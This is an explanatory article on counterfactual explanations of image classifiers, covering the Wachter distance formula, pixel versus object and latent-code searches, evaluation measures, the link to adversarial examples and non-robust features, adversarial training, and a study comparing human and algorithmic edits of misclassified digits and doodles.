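# Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers in terms of objects, shapes and concepts

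## What a counterfactual explanation of an image is

A counterfactual explanation of an image classification is a version of the image changed so that the classifier gives a different, chosen output, or a description of that change. Suppose a vision model labels a photograph of city traffic, taken through a car's windscreen, "cannot turn right". One counterfactual explanation is a copy of the photograph in which nearly every pixel has changed, but too slightly for a person to see. Another is the same photograph with a patch of a different street pasted over its right-hand side. A third shows the same street with the car on the right further away. A fourth is the sentence "no car on the right". All four can be correct for the same model, but most people could use only the last two.

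Counterfactual explanations belong to explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to make the decisions of machine learning models understandable. A modern image classifier is a neural network with millions of internal numbers, and reading them does not explain its decisions. A counterfactual explanation instead describes how the output depends on the input. The query image is the original photograph, whose label needs explaining. The target class is the label that the changed image should receive, here "can turn right".

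### What the classifier takes in and puts out

An image classifier takes in an image as numbers. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses street photographs 512 pixels wide and 256 high, so each photograph has 131,072 pixels with three colour values each, or 393,216 numbers. The classifier outputs a score for each label, and a threshold turns each score into yes or no.

Their labels come from BDD-OIA, a dataset of crowded street scenes built from dashboard video and introduced in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020). It has four yes-or-no labels: move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, and turn right. Each label records whether the action is possible, not what the driver did, so several can be "yes" at once. Annotators also ticked reasons from a fixed list of 21, such as "Obstacles on the right lane" and "Solid line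 on the right".

A classifier trained only on the four action labels is never given these human reasons, and it may reach the right answer for other reasons. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) gives the example of a model that labels a picture "cow", perhaps because of the animal's body or perhaps because of the grassland behind it. The grassland would be a spurious correlation, a feature that a model relies on although it is irrelevant to the intended task. A counterfactual explanation therefore describes the classifier, not traffic or cattle. If removing a car on the left changed the output from "cannot turn right" to "can turn right", that would be a good explanation of the classifier's decision, even though the classifier itself would be bad.

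The more common way to explain an image decision is a heatmap, or saliency map, which marks the areas of the image that most influenced the decision. For the street photograph, it might highlight the car on the right, but it wouldn't show whether the car's presence, its distance or its brake lights mattered. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, give the example of a self-driving car that stops at a traffic light. It is useful to know that the light influenced the decision, but one really wants to know that its being red was decisive. Zemni and colleagues also cite tests in which some heatmaps barely depended on the model and amounted to edge detectors. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, cite user studies in which heatmaps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the most similar training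 images did.

### The general formula

The standard recipe for finding a counterfactual goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, an article about what people can expect to learn when an automated system decides about them. In the form now common for images it reads:

$$\min_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y') + \lambda \cdot d(x, x')$$

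- $x$ is the query image and $x'$ a candidate for the changed image.
- $f$ is the classifier, so $f(x')$ is its output for the candidate.
- $y'$ is the target class.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the target class and small when the classifier assigns that class with confidence.
- $d$ is a distance, a number saying how much $x'$ differs from $x$.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is a positive number that sets the price of distance.

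An optimiser adjusts the image until the network's output fits the target, while the network's weights stay fixed. It starts from some $x'$, works out which small adjustment would lower the sum, makes it, and repeats. Training works in a similar way, except that the images stay fixed and the optimiser adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels.

If λ is very high, the search stays at the query image and the label never flips, but if λ is zero, any image that flips the label will do. Jacob and colleagues tested the effect of removing the distance term on portraits. With the term, a face recognition network matched 97.6% of the changed faces to the original person for a classifier of smiles, and 96.0% for a classifier of youth. Without it, the figures fell to 65.2% and 37.0%, so the search had reached the target class partly by changing the person's identity.

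Wachter and colleagues put λ on the prediction term instead of the distance. They minimise $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$ and raise λ until the output is close enough to the target. Dividing by λ gives the distance a weight of 1/λ, so a large λ in their article corresponds to a small one above. Both conventions are still in use. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) attaches λ to the prediction, while Jacob and colleagues attach it to the distance.

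In the article's opening example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have agreed at £45,000. This is easy to read because every number in $x$ belongs to a column with a name and a unit, so the difference between $x$ and $x'$ can be stated in a sentence. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that adds up the absolute changes, each divided by how much its column typically varies. Minimizing such a sum tends to leave most columns unchanged, which keeps the explanation short, whereas minimizing squared changes tends to change many columns slightly.

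Even with named columns, a poorly chosen distance can produce a nonsensical counterfactual. In one test they took a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades and looked for the changes that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. Under a plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4, and an exam score of 20.6. When they scaled each column by its spread, the nearest counterfactual for the same student and network had a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

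Photographs are much harder to explain with counterfactuals, because none of the 393,216 columns has a name that anyone would use. Wachter and colleagues noted that the same search, run on images, yields adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a model misclassifies them). They wanted a better account of what natural images look like before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images.

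They also warned that a counterfactual shows that the decision depends on the features it changes, but not whether it depends on the features it leaves alone. The same is true for images. Moving the car may flip the decision "cannot turn right", but the edited picture doesn't show whether painting a solid line on the road would flip it back. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) writes the turning decisions in BDD-OIA as rules in which a missing lane, an obstacle or a solid line is each enough to rule out the turn. Under such a rule, "no car on the right" is a counterfactual only when nothing else rules out the turn. If there is a solid line as well as a car, both have to be removed.

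### The unit of change

Everything in the formula except the distance $d$ is much the same whether the input is a loan application or an image of a street. The kind of explanation the formula produces depends on what $d$ counts.

| Unit of change | What the distance adds up | Possible answer for the street photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Differences in colour values | Faint noise over the whole picture |
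| Region | Patches exchanged with another photograph | The right-hand patch comes from a different street |
| Object | Things moved, added, removed or restyled | The car stands further off |
| Attribute | Changes in nameable properties | The same car with its brake lights off |
| Concept | Entries changed on a list of what the picture contains | "No car on the right" |

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose the car covers 6,000 pixels and moves clear of its old position. About 12,000 pixels then change, the ones it has left and the ones it now covers, which makes 36,000 colour values. If each changes by 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel distance is 10,800. Shifting every colour value in the original photograph by one step out of 255 instead, which nobody would notice, gives a pixel distance of about 1,540. The image with this invisible noise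 is therefore seven times closer to the query image in pixel distance than the image with the moved car. A search over objects could never return the noisy image, because moving the car counts as one change to the objects and adding the noise counts as none.

The choice of unit tends to depend on what the photographs show. Bird species differ in beaks and wings, which one can swap between photographs as regions. A portrait has few parts to move, but it has attributes such as age or a smile. A street scene contains dozens of separate objects, so Zemni and colleagues sum the distance object by object, counting position and appearance separately.

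Using a larger unit also rules out some explanations. The method of Jacob and colleagues keeps the layout of the scene fixed, so it can switch off a car's brake lights but cannot move the car. It would never reveal that a classifier relies on how far away the car is, whatever the value of λ. Choosing a unit therefore partly involves guessing what the classifier uses before the search begins.

### Generative models and latent codes

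The classifier reads only pixels, so somebody or something has to draw the street with the car in its new place. Most recent methods leave this to a generative model, a model trained to produce realistic images. It draws each image from a latent code, a list of numbers usually far shorter than the list of pixels. Changing a few of these numbers can change a smile or the colour of a traffic light, where changing a few pixel values would only leave specks. The search then runs over codes:

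$$\min_{z} \; L(f(G(z)), y') + \lambda \cdot d(z_x, z)$$

Here $G$ is the generative model, $z$ a candidate code and $z_x$ the code from which $G$ reconstructs the query image. Because $G$ has learned to generate plausible images, the search is much less likely to end in invisible noise. Early work used generative adversarial networks, which are often unstable to train, and variational autoencoders, which tend to produce blurry images. According to Oueslati and colleagues, diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, have since become the standard.

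The redrawn image $G(z_x)$ never matches the photograph exactly. Small differences remain in the final picture even where the search changed nothing, and a reader can mistake them for part of the explanation. Zemni and colleagues also require that the classifier give the redrawn image the same label as the photograph, because otherwise the result would explain a decision about a different picture.

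### Measuring whether a counterfactual is any good

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempted counterfactuals that the model assigns to the target class. This measure is easy to game. Bender and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that a method that returned the same typical image of the target class for every query would score perfectly.

Proximity, which rules out that trick, is how close the changed image is to the query image under a stated distance, often LPIPS. This measure, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), estimates how different two images look to a person by comparing the responses they produce inside a trained neural network. Zemni and colleagues found that LPIPS gives disproportionate weight to structural changes, which puts a method that moves cars at a disadvantage against one that only recolours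 them.

Realism is how much the changed image looks like a real image of its kind. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which scores how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. For both LPIPS and FID, a lower score means a closer resemblance.

Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relies on, matters most and is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a list of what the model relies on. Bender and colleagues (2026) estimate it by training a second classifier to imitate the first, from a different starting point, and counting how many of the changes that flip the first classifier's prediction also flip the second's. A change that exploits an accident in one network's weights will often fail on the other. They concede that a noise pattern able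 to fool every classifier trained on the same data would pass this test.

The four measures can conflict. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that the field has put too much emphasis on realism and proximity. They prefer a crude picture that correctly shows what the classifier uses to a beautiful one that does not. They also describe a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", where the smallest change that flips the prediction may be a faint mixture of changes to unrelated pixels. They consider a clear change to the mouth a better explanation, even though it is larger. This seems right for explanations that people are meant to read. The 2026 paper goes further and reports neither FID nor LPIPS, on the grounds that FID evaluates a set of images when the user has only one, and that proximity rewards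 many small changes scattered over the picture.

### Three ways of being useful to people

A counterfactual is useful to a loan applicant because it shows what to change before applying again. With a street photograph, there is no applicant trying to get a different decision. The reader is more likely to be an engineer, an inspector or a passenger who wants to know what the model does, and "useful" can then mean at least three things.

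People may rate the explanation as clear or convincing. They may be able to predict the model's output on new inputs, which researchers call simulatability and Zemni and colleagues use as their definition of understanding a model. Or they may find the model's faults, such as a spurious correlation that nobody had told them to look for.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose the right-turn classifier also reacts, wrongly, to cars on the left. One person may like the dozen sharp, realistic counterfactuals they have seen and still predict the classifier's output badly on the next photograph. Another may predict well without noticing the fault, because most of the new photographs have cars on both sides or on neither. A third may spot the fault at once but be no better at predicting the output for borderline scenes. Zemni and colleagues therefore tested prediction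 and fault-finding separately, on a driving classifier into which they had built a similar flaw.

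## The smallest pixel change and why it explains little

Wachter and colleagues noted that the general formula yields adversarial examples when the search runs on pixels. Browne and Swift point out in *Semantics and explanation* (2020) that researchers had been using an equivalent search to fool image classifiers since 2014, three years before Wachter and colleagues proposed it as a way to explain decisions.

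### The gradient-sign step

The full search takes many small steps, but a single step often flips the label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced what they called the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $J$ is the loss for that label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry for each colour value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function reduces each entry to its direction, plus or minus one, so every colour value moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$. To aim for a chosen class, one uses the loss for that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

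The method treats the network as if it were linear near the image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this approximation is close enough because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. In their best-known demonstration, they used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 to change the label that a large network gave to a photograph. For that network, this value corresponded to the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

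### A linear example

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the label changes to the target class when the score rises above zero. The image is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the image scores −5. The logistic function converts that score to a probability of 0.7% for the target class.

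Now shift every input by 1/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift adds only 0.00004 to the score, but there are 150,528 of them:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

The score rises to 0.9 and the probability to 71%, although nobody could see the difference. The direction of the shifts matters more than their size. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.015, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel out.

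A visible change can produce the same distance of 5.9, for example when each of the 7,500 inputs in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels shifts by about 20/255.

| Change | Inputs changed | Shift of each input | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 150,528 | 1/255 | 590 | 1.5 |
| One patch | 7,500 | 20/255 | 590 | 6.8 |

The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The invisible change is therefore much smaller under L2, so a search that minimises L2 would choose it over the other. Under L1, the kind of distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended for loan applications, the two changes are the same size. If the weights were unequal, a search with L1 would change the inputs with the largest weights, wherever they were in the picture, and these need not form a patch or anything else people would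 recognise.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the gradient-sign step on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, though people could still read the digits. For a linear classifier, the added pattern is the sign of each weight, so it correctly shows which way each pixel pushes the decision. But Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person looking at the pattern would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

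### What separates an explanation from an attack

Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial examples differ from explanations because researchers had made them using unsuitable distance measures and because the altered images fell outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Against the first, they cite experiments in which changing a single pixel made a network misclassify most of the images tested. No change could be sparser, and people can see it, but it explains nothing about the label. Against the second, they note that adversarial images have fooled classifiers even after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

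They conclude that the two procedures are formally equivalent but differ in whether the changed quantities mean anything to people, as incomes do and single pixels do not. An explanation of an image classifier would therefore need to use quantities inside the network that people can name. In their invented example, the network labelled a picture "building" because a hidden unit that usually responds to hubcaps had a value of 0.32, and at 0.87 the label would have been "car". They admit that real units rarely respond to only one kind of object. Researchers had found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

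Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, denies that the two are the same thing and defines them separately:

- A counterfactual is the closest input that receives a different output, whether or not that output is correct.
- An adversarial is any input within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ that receives a different output, where that output is wrong.

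The main argument for separating counterfactuals from adversarials is a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. It would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks much like the original 3, but it would have no adversarials because nobody could fool it. Freiesleben also argues that the difference cannot be whether the inputs are meaningful. An applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than they own has deceived the bank's model with an input that everyone understands. Some methods also seem to explain image decisions well without any named inputs, for example by exchanging regions between photographs.

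In the copy of the street photograph with invisible noise, the car still blocks the turn, so the new output, "can turn right", is wrong and the copy is an adversarial. It may also be the closest image with a different output, which would make it a counterfactual as well. Freiesleben's definitions allow this, but they don't explain why the picture is so uninformative. If erasing a car on the left flips the output while the right-hand lane stays blocked, the new output is also wrong. With a generous $\varepsilon$, that edited picture is an adversarial too, yet it would be very useful to an engineer.

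Misclassification is a good test of whether an image can serve as an attack, but not of whether it explains anything. Browne and Swift seem closer to the truth about explanation, and Freiesleben partly concedes their point by defining a counterfactual explanation as a presentation that a human can understand. However, the exchanged regions show that Browne and Swift are wrong in one respect, because the individual inputs need no names as long as people can recognise the change as a whole.

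### Patterns that people cannot see

A serious objection to dismissing the invisible change as a failed explanation is that the classifier may really be using patterns that people cannot see. If so, the noise would be the accurate explanation and the moved car would be misleading. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave the best-known evidence that classifiers use such patterns.

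They call any function that turns an image into a number a feature. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature $f$ is useful if it goes along with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the most damaging small change $\delta$ that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

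A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. It helps the classifier label ordinary photographs, but an invisible change to the image can make it indicate a wrong label.

To show that such features exist, they took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a wrong class for each training image. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the chosen class, then changed its label to match. To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with wrong labels, such as dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

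The invisible alterations must have contained information about what real members of each class look like, because the new network learned from them. When the wrong classes were picked at random, it classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class was always replaced with the same wrong one, so everything visible in the training images pointed to the wrong answer. The network still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly.

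If a classifier owes part of its accuracy to patterns that look like noise to people, a counterfactual made of noise can be faithful to that part, while a readable one, such as a clean picture of a moved car, leaves it out. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on these patterns, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that methods which force an explanation to look sensible hide features that the model uses.

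That conclusion seems slightly too strong. If moving the car changes the output, the readable picture correctly shows that the car's position matters. Like any counterfactual, the picture is incomplete, but it misleads only readers who take it as a full explanation.

Not every invisible change shows this kind of pattern, either. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and measured how much each adversarial example changed the copies' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between real images of the two classes. When each colour value could shift by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the successful examples scored below 0.1, meaning they hardly affected the copies' output. Most of the smallest changes therefore exploit accidents in one network's weights. When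 the limit was 8/255, only 0.2% of the successful examples scored below 0.1.

Such an accident reveals little even about the network that has it. Crawford and colleagues built adversarial examples designed not to carry over to other copies of the network, then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured them. The attacked network went back to the original label in 85.7% of cases, whereas ordinary adversarial examples, made with pixel-value changes of up to 16/255, kept their target label in 95.1%. This is a difficulty for any definition that requires the closest possible counterfactual, as Freiesleben's does, because the closest one is the most likely to be an accident.

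Two other papers question how alien the remaining patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features also help networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. On CIFAR-10, the worst of four training methods still reached 79.1% of its usual accuracy with robust features, but only 30.7% with non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This is a good reason not to regard them as deep facts about cats and dogs, but it doesn't help explain a classifier trained in the ordinary way, which takes those shortcuts. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, showing those parts more clearly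 could close part of the gap between faithful and readable explanations.

### Training the classifier to resist small changes

A better distance alone would not remove the noise. Freiesleben observes that any sensible distance has to treat two images that look identical as close, so the noisy copy still counts as a small change. One can instead change the classifier or the set of images that the search can reach.

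Adversarial training changes the classifier. It replaces the usual training goal with

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\max_{\delta} \; J(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\,\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. For each training image, the procedure first looks for the most damaging change within a set limit, and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the changed image its original label anyway. In the linear example the most damaging shift of 1/255 costs 5.9 points, which is 1/255 times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. Training can lower that cost only by shrinking weights, so it tends to abandon inputs that each contribute a tiny amount of evidence. Flipping the label afterwards takes larger shifts, which people are more likely to see.

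Adversarial training cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' handwritten-digit network on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's weights also became more localised and easier to interpret. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest shift that changes the features a CIFAR-10 network shares with its copies. This shift averaged about 3/255 for an ordinary network and 13/255 after adversarial training.

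*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals to train the model. The method repeatedly searches for counterfactuals of the current model during training and penalises the model when they differ from real examples of the target class. It aims to make the model's faithful counterfactuals also resemble real data, and it reduced the paper's measure of implausibility by up to 90%.

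Oueslati and colleagues describe robust image models as often significantly less accurate than standard ones. A classifier that gives up useful but fragile patterns has less information to use, and Ilyas and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical setting that robust training can rule out the most accurate solution. But they also describe a setting in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network on normal digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

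A worse problem for explanation is that the robust classifier is a different classifier. Its counterfactuals may be clear and faithful, but an engineer can't learn from them what the model already installed in the car relies on. One aim of *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) is therefore to explain ordinary classifiers without the help of a robust one.

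### Searching a latent code instead of pixels

The other remedy leaves the classifier alone and lets the search change only the latent code. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use a particularly simple version. Starting from the query image's code $z$, they repeat one update until the classifier's score $f$ for the target class reaches a chosen value, with $G$ again the generative model:

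$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

The step size is $\eta$. This is an adversarial attack applied to the code, without the sign function. It has no distance term, so there is no λ to tune. The result stays near the query image only because the search starts there and stops as soon as it reaches the target score.

The noise mostly disappears because the method finds how the score depends on the code by passing the classifier's pixel gradient back through the generative model. This removes any part of the gradient that no change to the code could produce in the image. A search over codes cannot set each pixel value independently, as the attacker in the linear example could with all 150,528 inputs.

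Goldwasser and Hooker first tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits 28 pixels square. They trained a small classifier for a single pass through the data so that it would make enough mistakes to study, and it reached 97% accuracy. The generative model compressed each digit's 784 pixels into a code of 64 numbers. To correct a 6 misread as a 0, the search gradually lengthened the stroke at the top left. A 7 misread as a 1 had a tip that dipped down, and an 8 misread as a 1 had an unconnected base. The method also turned correctly read digits into others, such as a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong. These changes to strokes are easy to name, but whether people correcting the same digits would change the same strokes is a separate question.

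The second test used CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Goldwasser and Hooker trained four classifiers, which reached test accuracies of 91% for smiling, 90% for gender, 87% for youth and 80% for attractiveness. The search moved each prediction to 0.75 or 0.25, depending on which side it started on. The change is obvious in three of the six examples they show for smiling and subtle in the others. Counterfactuals for the other classifiers altered several things at once. For example, an older version of a woman had whiter hair and less makeup, and a male version lacked makeup, lipstick and wavy hair.

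To put such changes into words, they trained a simple predictor $g_a$ for each labelled attribute $a$, such as lipstick, and scored the attribute by how much its prediction changed:

$$\phi_a = g_a(x') - g_a(x)$$

Averaged over 100 counterfactuals, the scores linked makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows with youth, attractiveness and femininity. Goldwasser and Hooker conclude that these features drive the classifiers' predictions. The scores are weaker evidence than that, because their formula doesn't include the classifier $f$. A high score for lipstick means that lipstick appeared or disappeared when the prediction flipped. It may have changed only because makeup and lipstick usually occur together in the photographs used to train the generative model. Testing whether lipstick matters by itself would require changing only the lipstick and running the classifier again.

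The scores can also omit what changed. In one counterfactual for gender, the person's hair below the ears disappeared, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so the scores didn't include this change. In other cases, the redrawn face already differed from the photograph in its profile, eyes or hair before the search began. Goldwasser and Hooker did not compare their method with a wide range of others because ease of use mattered more to them than producing the best pictures.

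Searching in a latent code does not guarantee a faithful answer either. Bender and colleagues (2025) warn that classifiers also have accidental local quirks among realistic images, so a search confined to such images can still end in an adversarial example, though a better-looking one. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) likewise cautions that explanations from generative models often fail to match the classifier's actual decision logic. A generative model of faces can draw mouths, hair and lipstick, but it may be unable to draw the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. If a smile classifier relies partly on such a pattern, the search may still return a picture that shows a changed mouth and gives no sign that the pattern is missing from the explanation.

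## What people change when they correct a misclassified drawing

Searching over latent codes usually produces a change that people can see, whereas searching over pixels often produces noise. Neither result shows which changes people would make themselves. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) had people edit misclassified images so that the classifier would label them correctly, and compared the edits with those of four counterfactual algorithms.

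### The editing task

The researchers trained a small neural network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It classified 98.93% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and they picked 50 of its 107 mistakes at random. A second network classified sketches from QuickDraw, a Google collection of 50 million doodles that people had drawn in 20 seconds each. It sorted the sketches into five categories (bicycle, giraffe, helicopter, mushroom and pizza) with 97.02% accuracy, and the researchers picked 30 of its 447 mistakes.

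Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and another five edited the doodles as a pilot. Each image came with the network's label and the correct one. The editing tool enlarged the image, provided a pen, an eraser and a reset button, and shrank the result back to its original size. For a 5 that the network had labelled a 3, for example, participants were asked to change the image "to help the program correctly label the image as a 5". Half of the digit group were instead asked to make "the smallest possible changes needed", which is what most counterfactual algorithms are designed to find.

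The participants produced 2,250 edited images. Each algorithm returns only one image per mistake, so Delaney and colleagues averaged all the human edits of each image into a single picture before comparing it with the algorithms' images.

### Four algorithms and three yardsticks

The algorithms date from 2017 to 2019, and each took the correct label as its target class.

- Min-Edit is the pixel search of Wachter and colleagues with an L1 distance.
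- CEM-PN also searches over pixels, but adds a penalty when an autoencoder (a network trained to compress images and redraw them) redraws the result badly, a sign that it looks unlike the training data.
- VLK adds a pull towards a prototype of the target class, which it computes by averaging the compressed codes of the five nearest examples of that class.
- Revise searches the latent code of a variational autoencoder in small steps until the label flips.

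Delaney and colleagues first measured how far each edited image was from the query image, in L1 and L2 distance.

To measure fit to the data they used five scores. MC-Mean is the average probability that the network gives the target class while random parts of it are switched off, and MC-Std is how much its predictions vary under this treatment. 10-LOF is higher when an image lies among its neighbours in the data and lower when it stands apart. IM1 uses two autoencoders, one trained only on the target class and the other only on the class that the network had wrongly chosen:

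$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x' - AE_{\text{target}}(x') \rVert^2}{\lVert x' - AE_{\text{original}}(x') \rVert^2}$$

A value below 1 means that the target-class autoencoder redraws the edited image $x'$ more accurately. R%-Sub measures the accuracy of a simple nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the edited images. For the digits, it is that accuracy as a percentage of the 75.57% the classifier achieves when trained on 50 typical digits.

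The last yardstick was closeness to a typical member of the target class. An algorithm selected real images that together represent the class well, and a score called Grad-Cos compared each edited image with these prototypes:

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta J(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta J(p)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta J(x') \rVert \; \lVert \nabla_\theta J(p) \rVert}$$

Here $p$ is a prototype, $J$ the loss and $\theta$ the network's weights. Each gradient describes how training on that image would adjust the weights, so a score near 1 means that training on either image would adjust them in much the same way.

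### People made larger edits than most of the algorithms

People changed the digits more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did, in both L1 and L2 distance (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Revise made larger changes than people did in L1 distance, but the difference in L2 was not reliable. The results for the doodles were similar, though Revise found no counterfactual for many of them.

The 21 participants told to change as little as possible made significantly smaller edits than the other 21 (p < 0.001). Delaney and colleagues report that even these smaller edits were larger than the algorithms', though this presumably holds only for the three algorithms other than Revise.

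The scores for fit to the data were as follows, with digits first and doodles second in each cell:

| Score | People | Min-Edit | CEM-PN | VLK | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Mean (higher is better) | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
| MC-Std (lower is better) | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.03 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 0.98 / 1.02 | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / 0.99 |
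| 10-LOF (higher is better) | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| R%-Sub (higher is better) | 50.05 / 55.98 | 42.72 / 41.29 | 43.17 / 41.46 | 49.25 / 45.85 | 45.76 / 49.42 |

Delaney and colleagues describe the human edits as much more representative of the target class than the algorithms' edits. The MC-Mean scores strongly support this, but the other scores are less clear. People have the best value in six of the ten comparisons, in some cases by a tiny margin. On the digits, the human R%-Sub score corresponds to a classifier that is right about 38% of the time, compared with 37% for VLK. Averaging may also have improved the human edits' scores, since the mean of 42 drawings loses the oddities of each one. But it can't explain the difference in distance, because an averaged picture is never further from the query image than the individual drawings are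 on average.

On Grad-Cos, the human edits were closer to the prototypes than those of all four algorithms, for both digits and doodles. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew rotor blades on it, while the algorithms altered a few pixels imperceptibly or, in the case of Revise, found nothing. When it misclassified an unfinished pizza as a mushroom, people completed the pizza. People also added marks more often than they erased them. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people make larger, meaningful edits that bring the image closer to a typical member of the target class.

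### Drawing a correction is not learning about a model

Delaney and colleagues go on to say that people prefer counterfactual explanations of this kind, but the experiment doesn't show that, because nobody in it chose between explanations, rated them or learned from them. The participants produced corrections, and because they were asked to help the program, they had good reason to exaggerate, for example by drawing an unmistakable 5. The 2023 journal version adds an analysis of "explanation goals" to account for the gap between people and algorithms, which is probably the right place to look for the cause.

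Some of the difference in size also comes from the set-up, which made it easier for the algorithms to keep their edits small. They could check the network's output at every step and stop once the label flipped. The procedure, as described, gave people no such feedback, so they had to guess how much to change. People also drew with a pen, which leaves a full stroke, so they couldn't darken a pixel by a single shade as an algorithm can.

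A human correction reveals little about the network. The participants knew nothing about it except its wrong answer, so their edits show what people think a 5 looks like. If someone lengthens the top bar of the 5 and straightens its back, and the network then classifies the drawing as a 5, either change alone may have been enough. Editing only one stroke would produce a less typical 5 but give better evidence of what the network relies on.

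Studies of how people respond to counterfactuals have given mixed results. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites an experiment by Tominaga and colleagues in which counterfactuals optimised to make few, small changes often did not match users' preferences. But Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, found that people in an abstract task learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. The two findings are compatible if people don't always learn most from the explanations they like.

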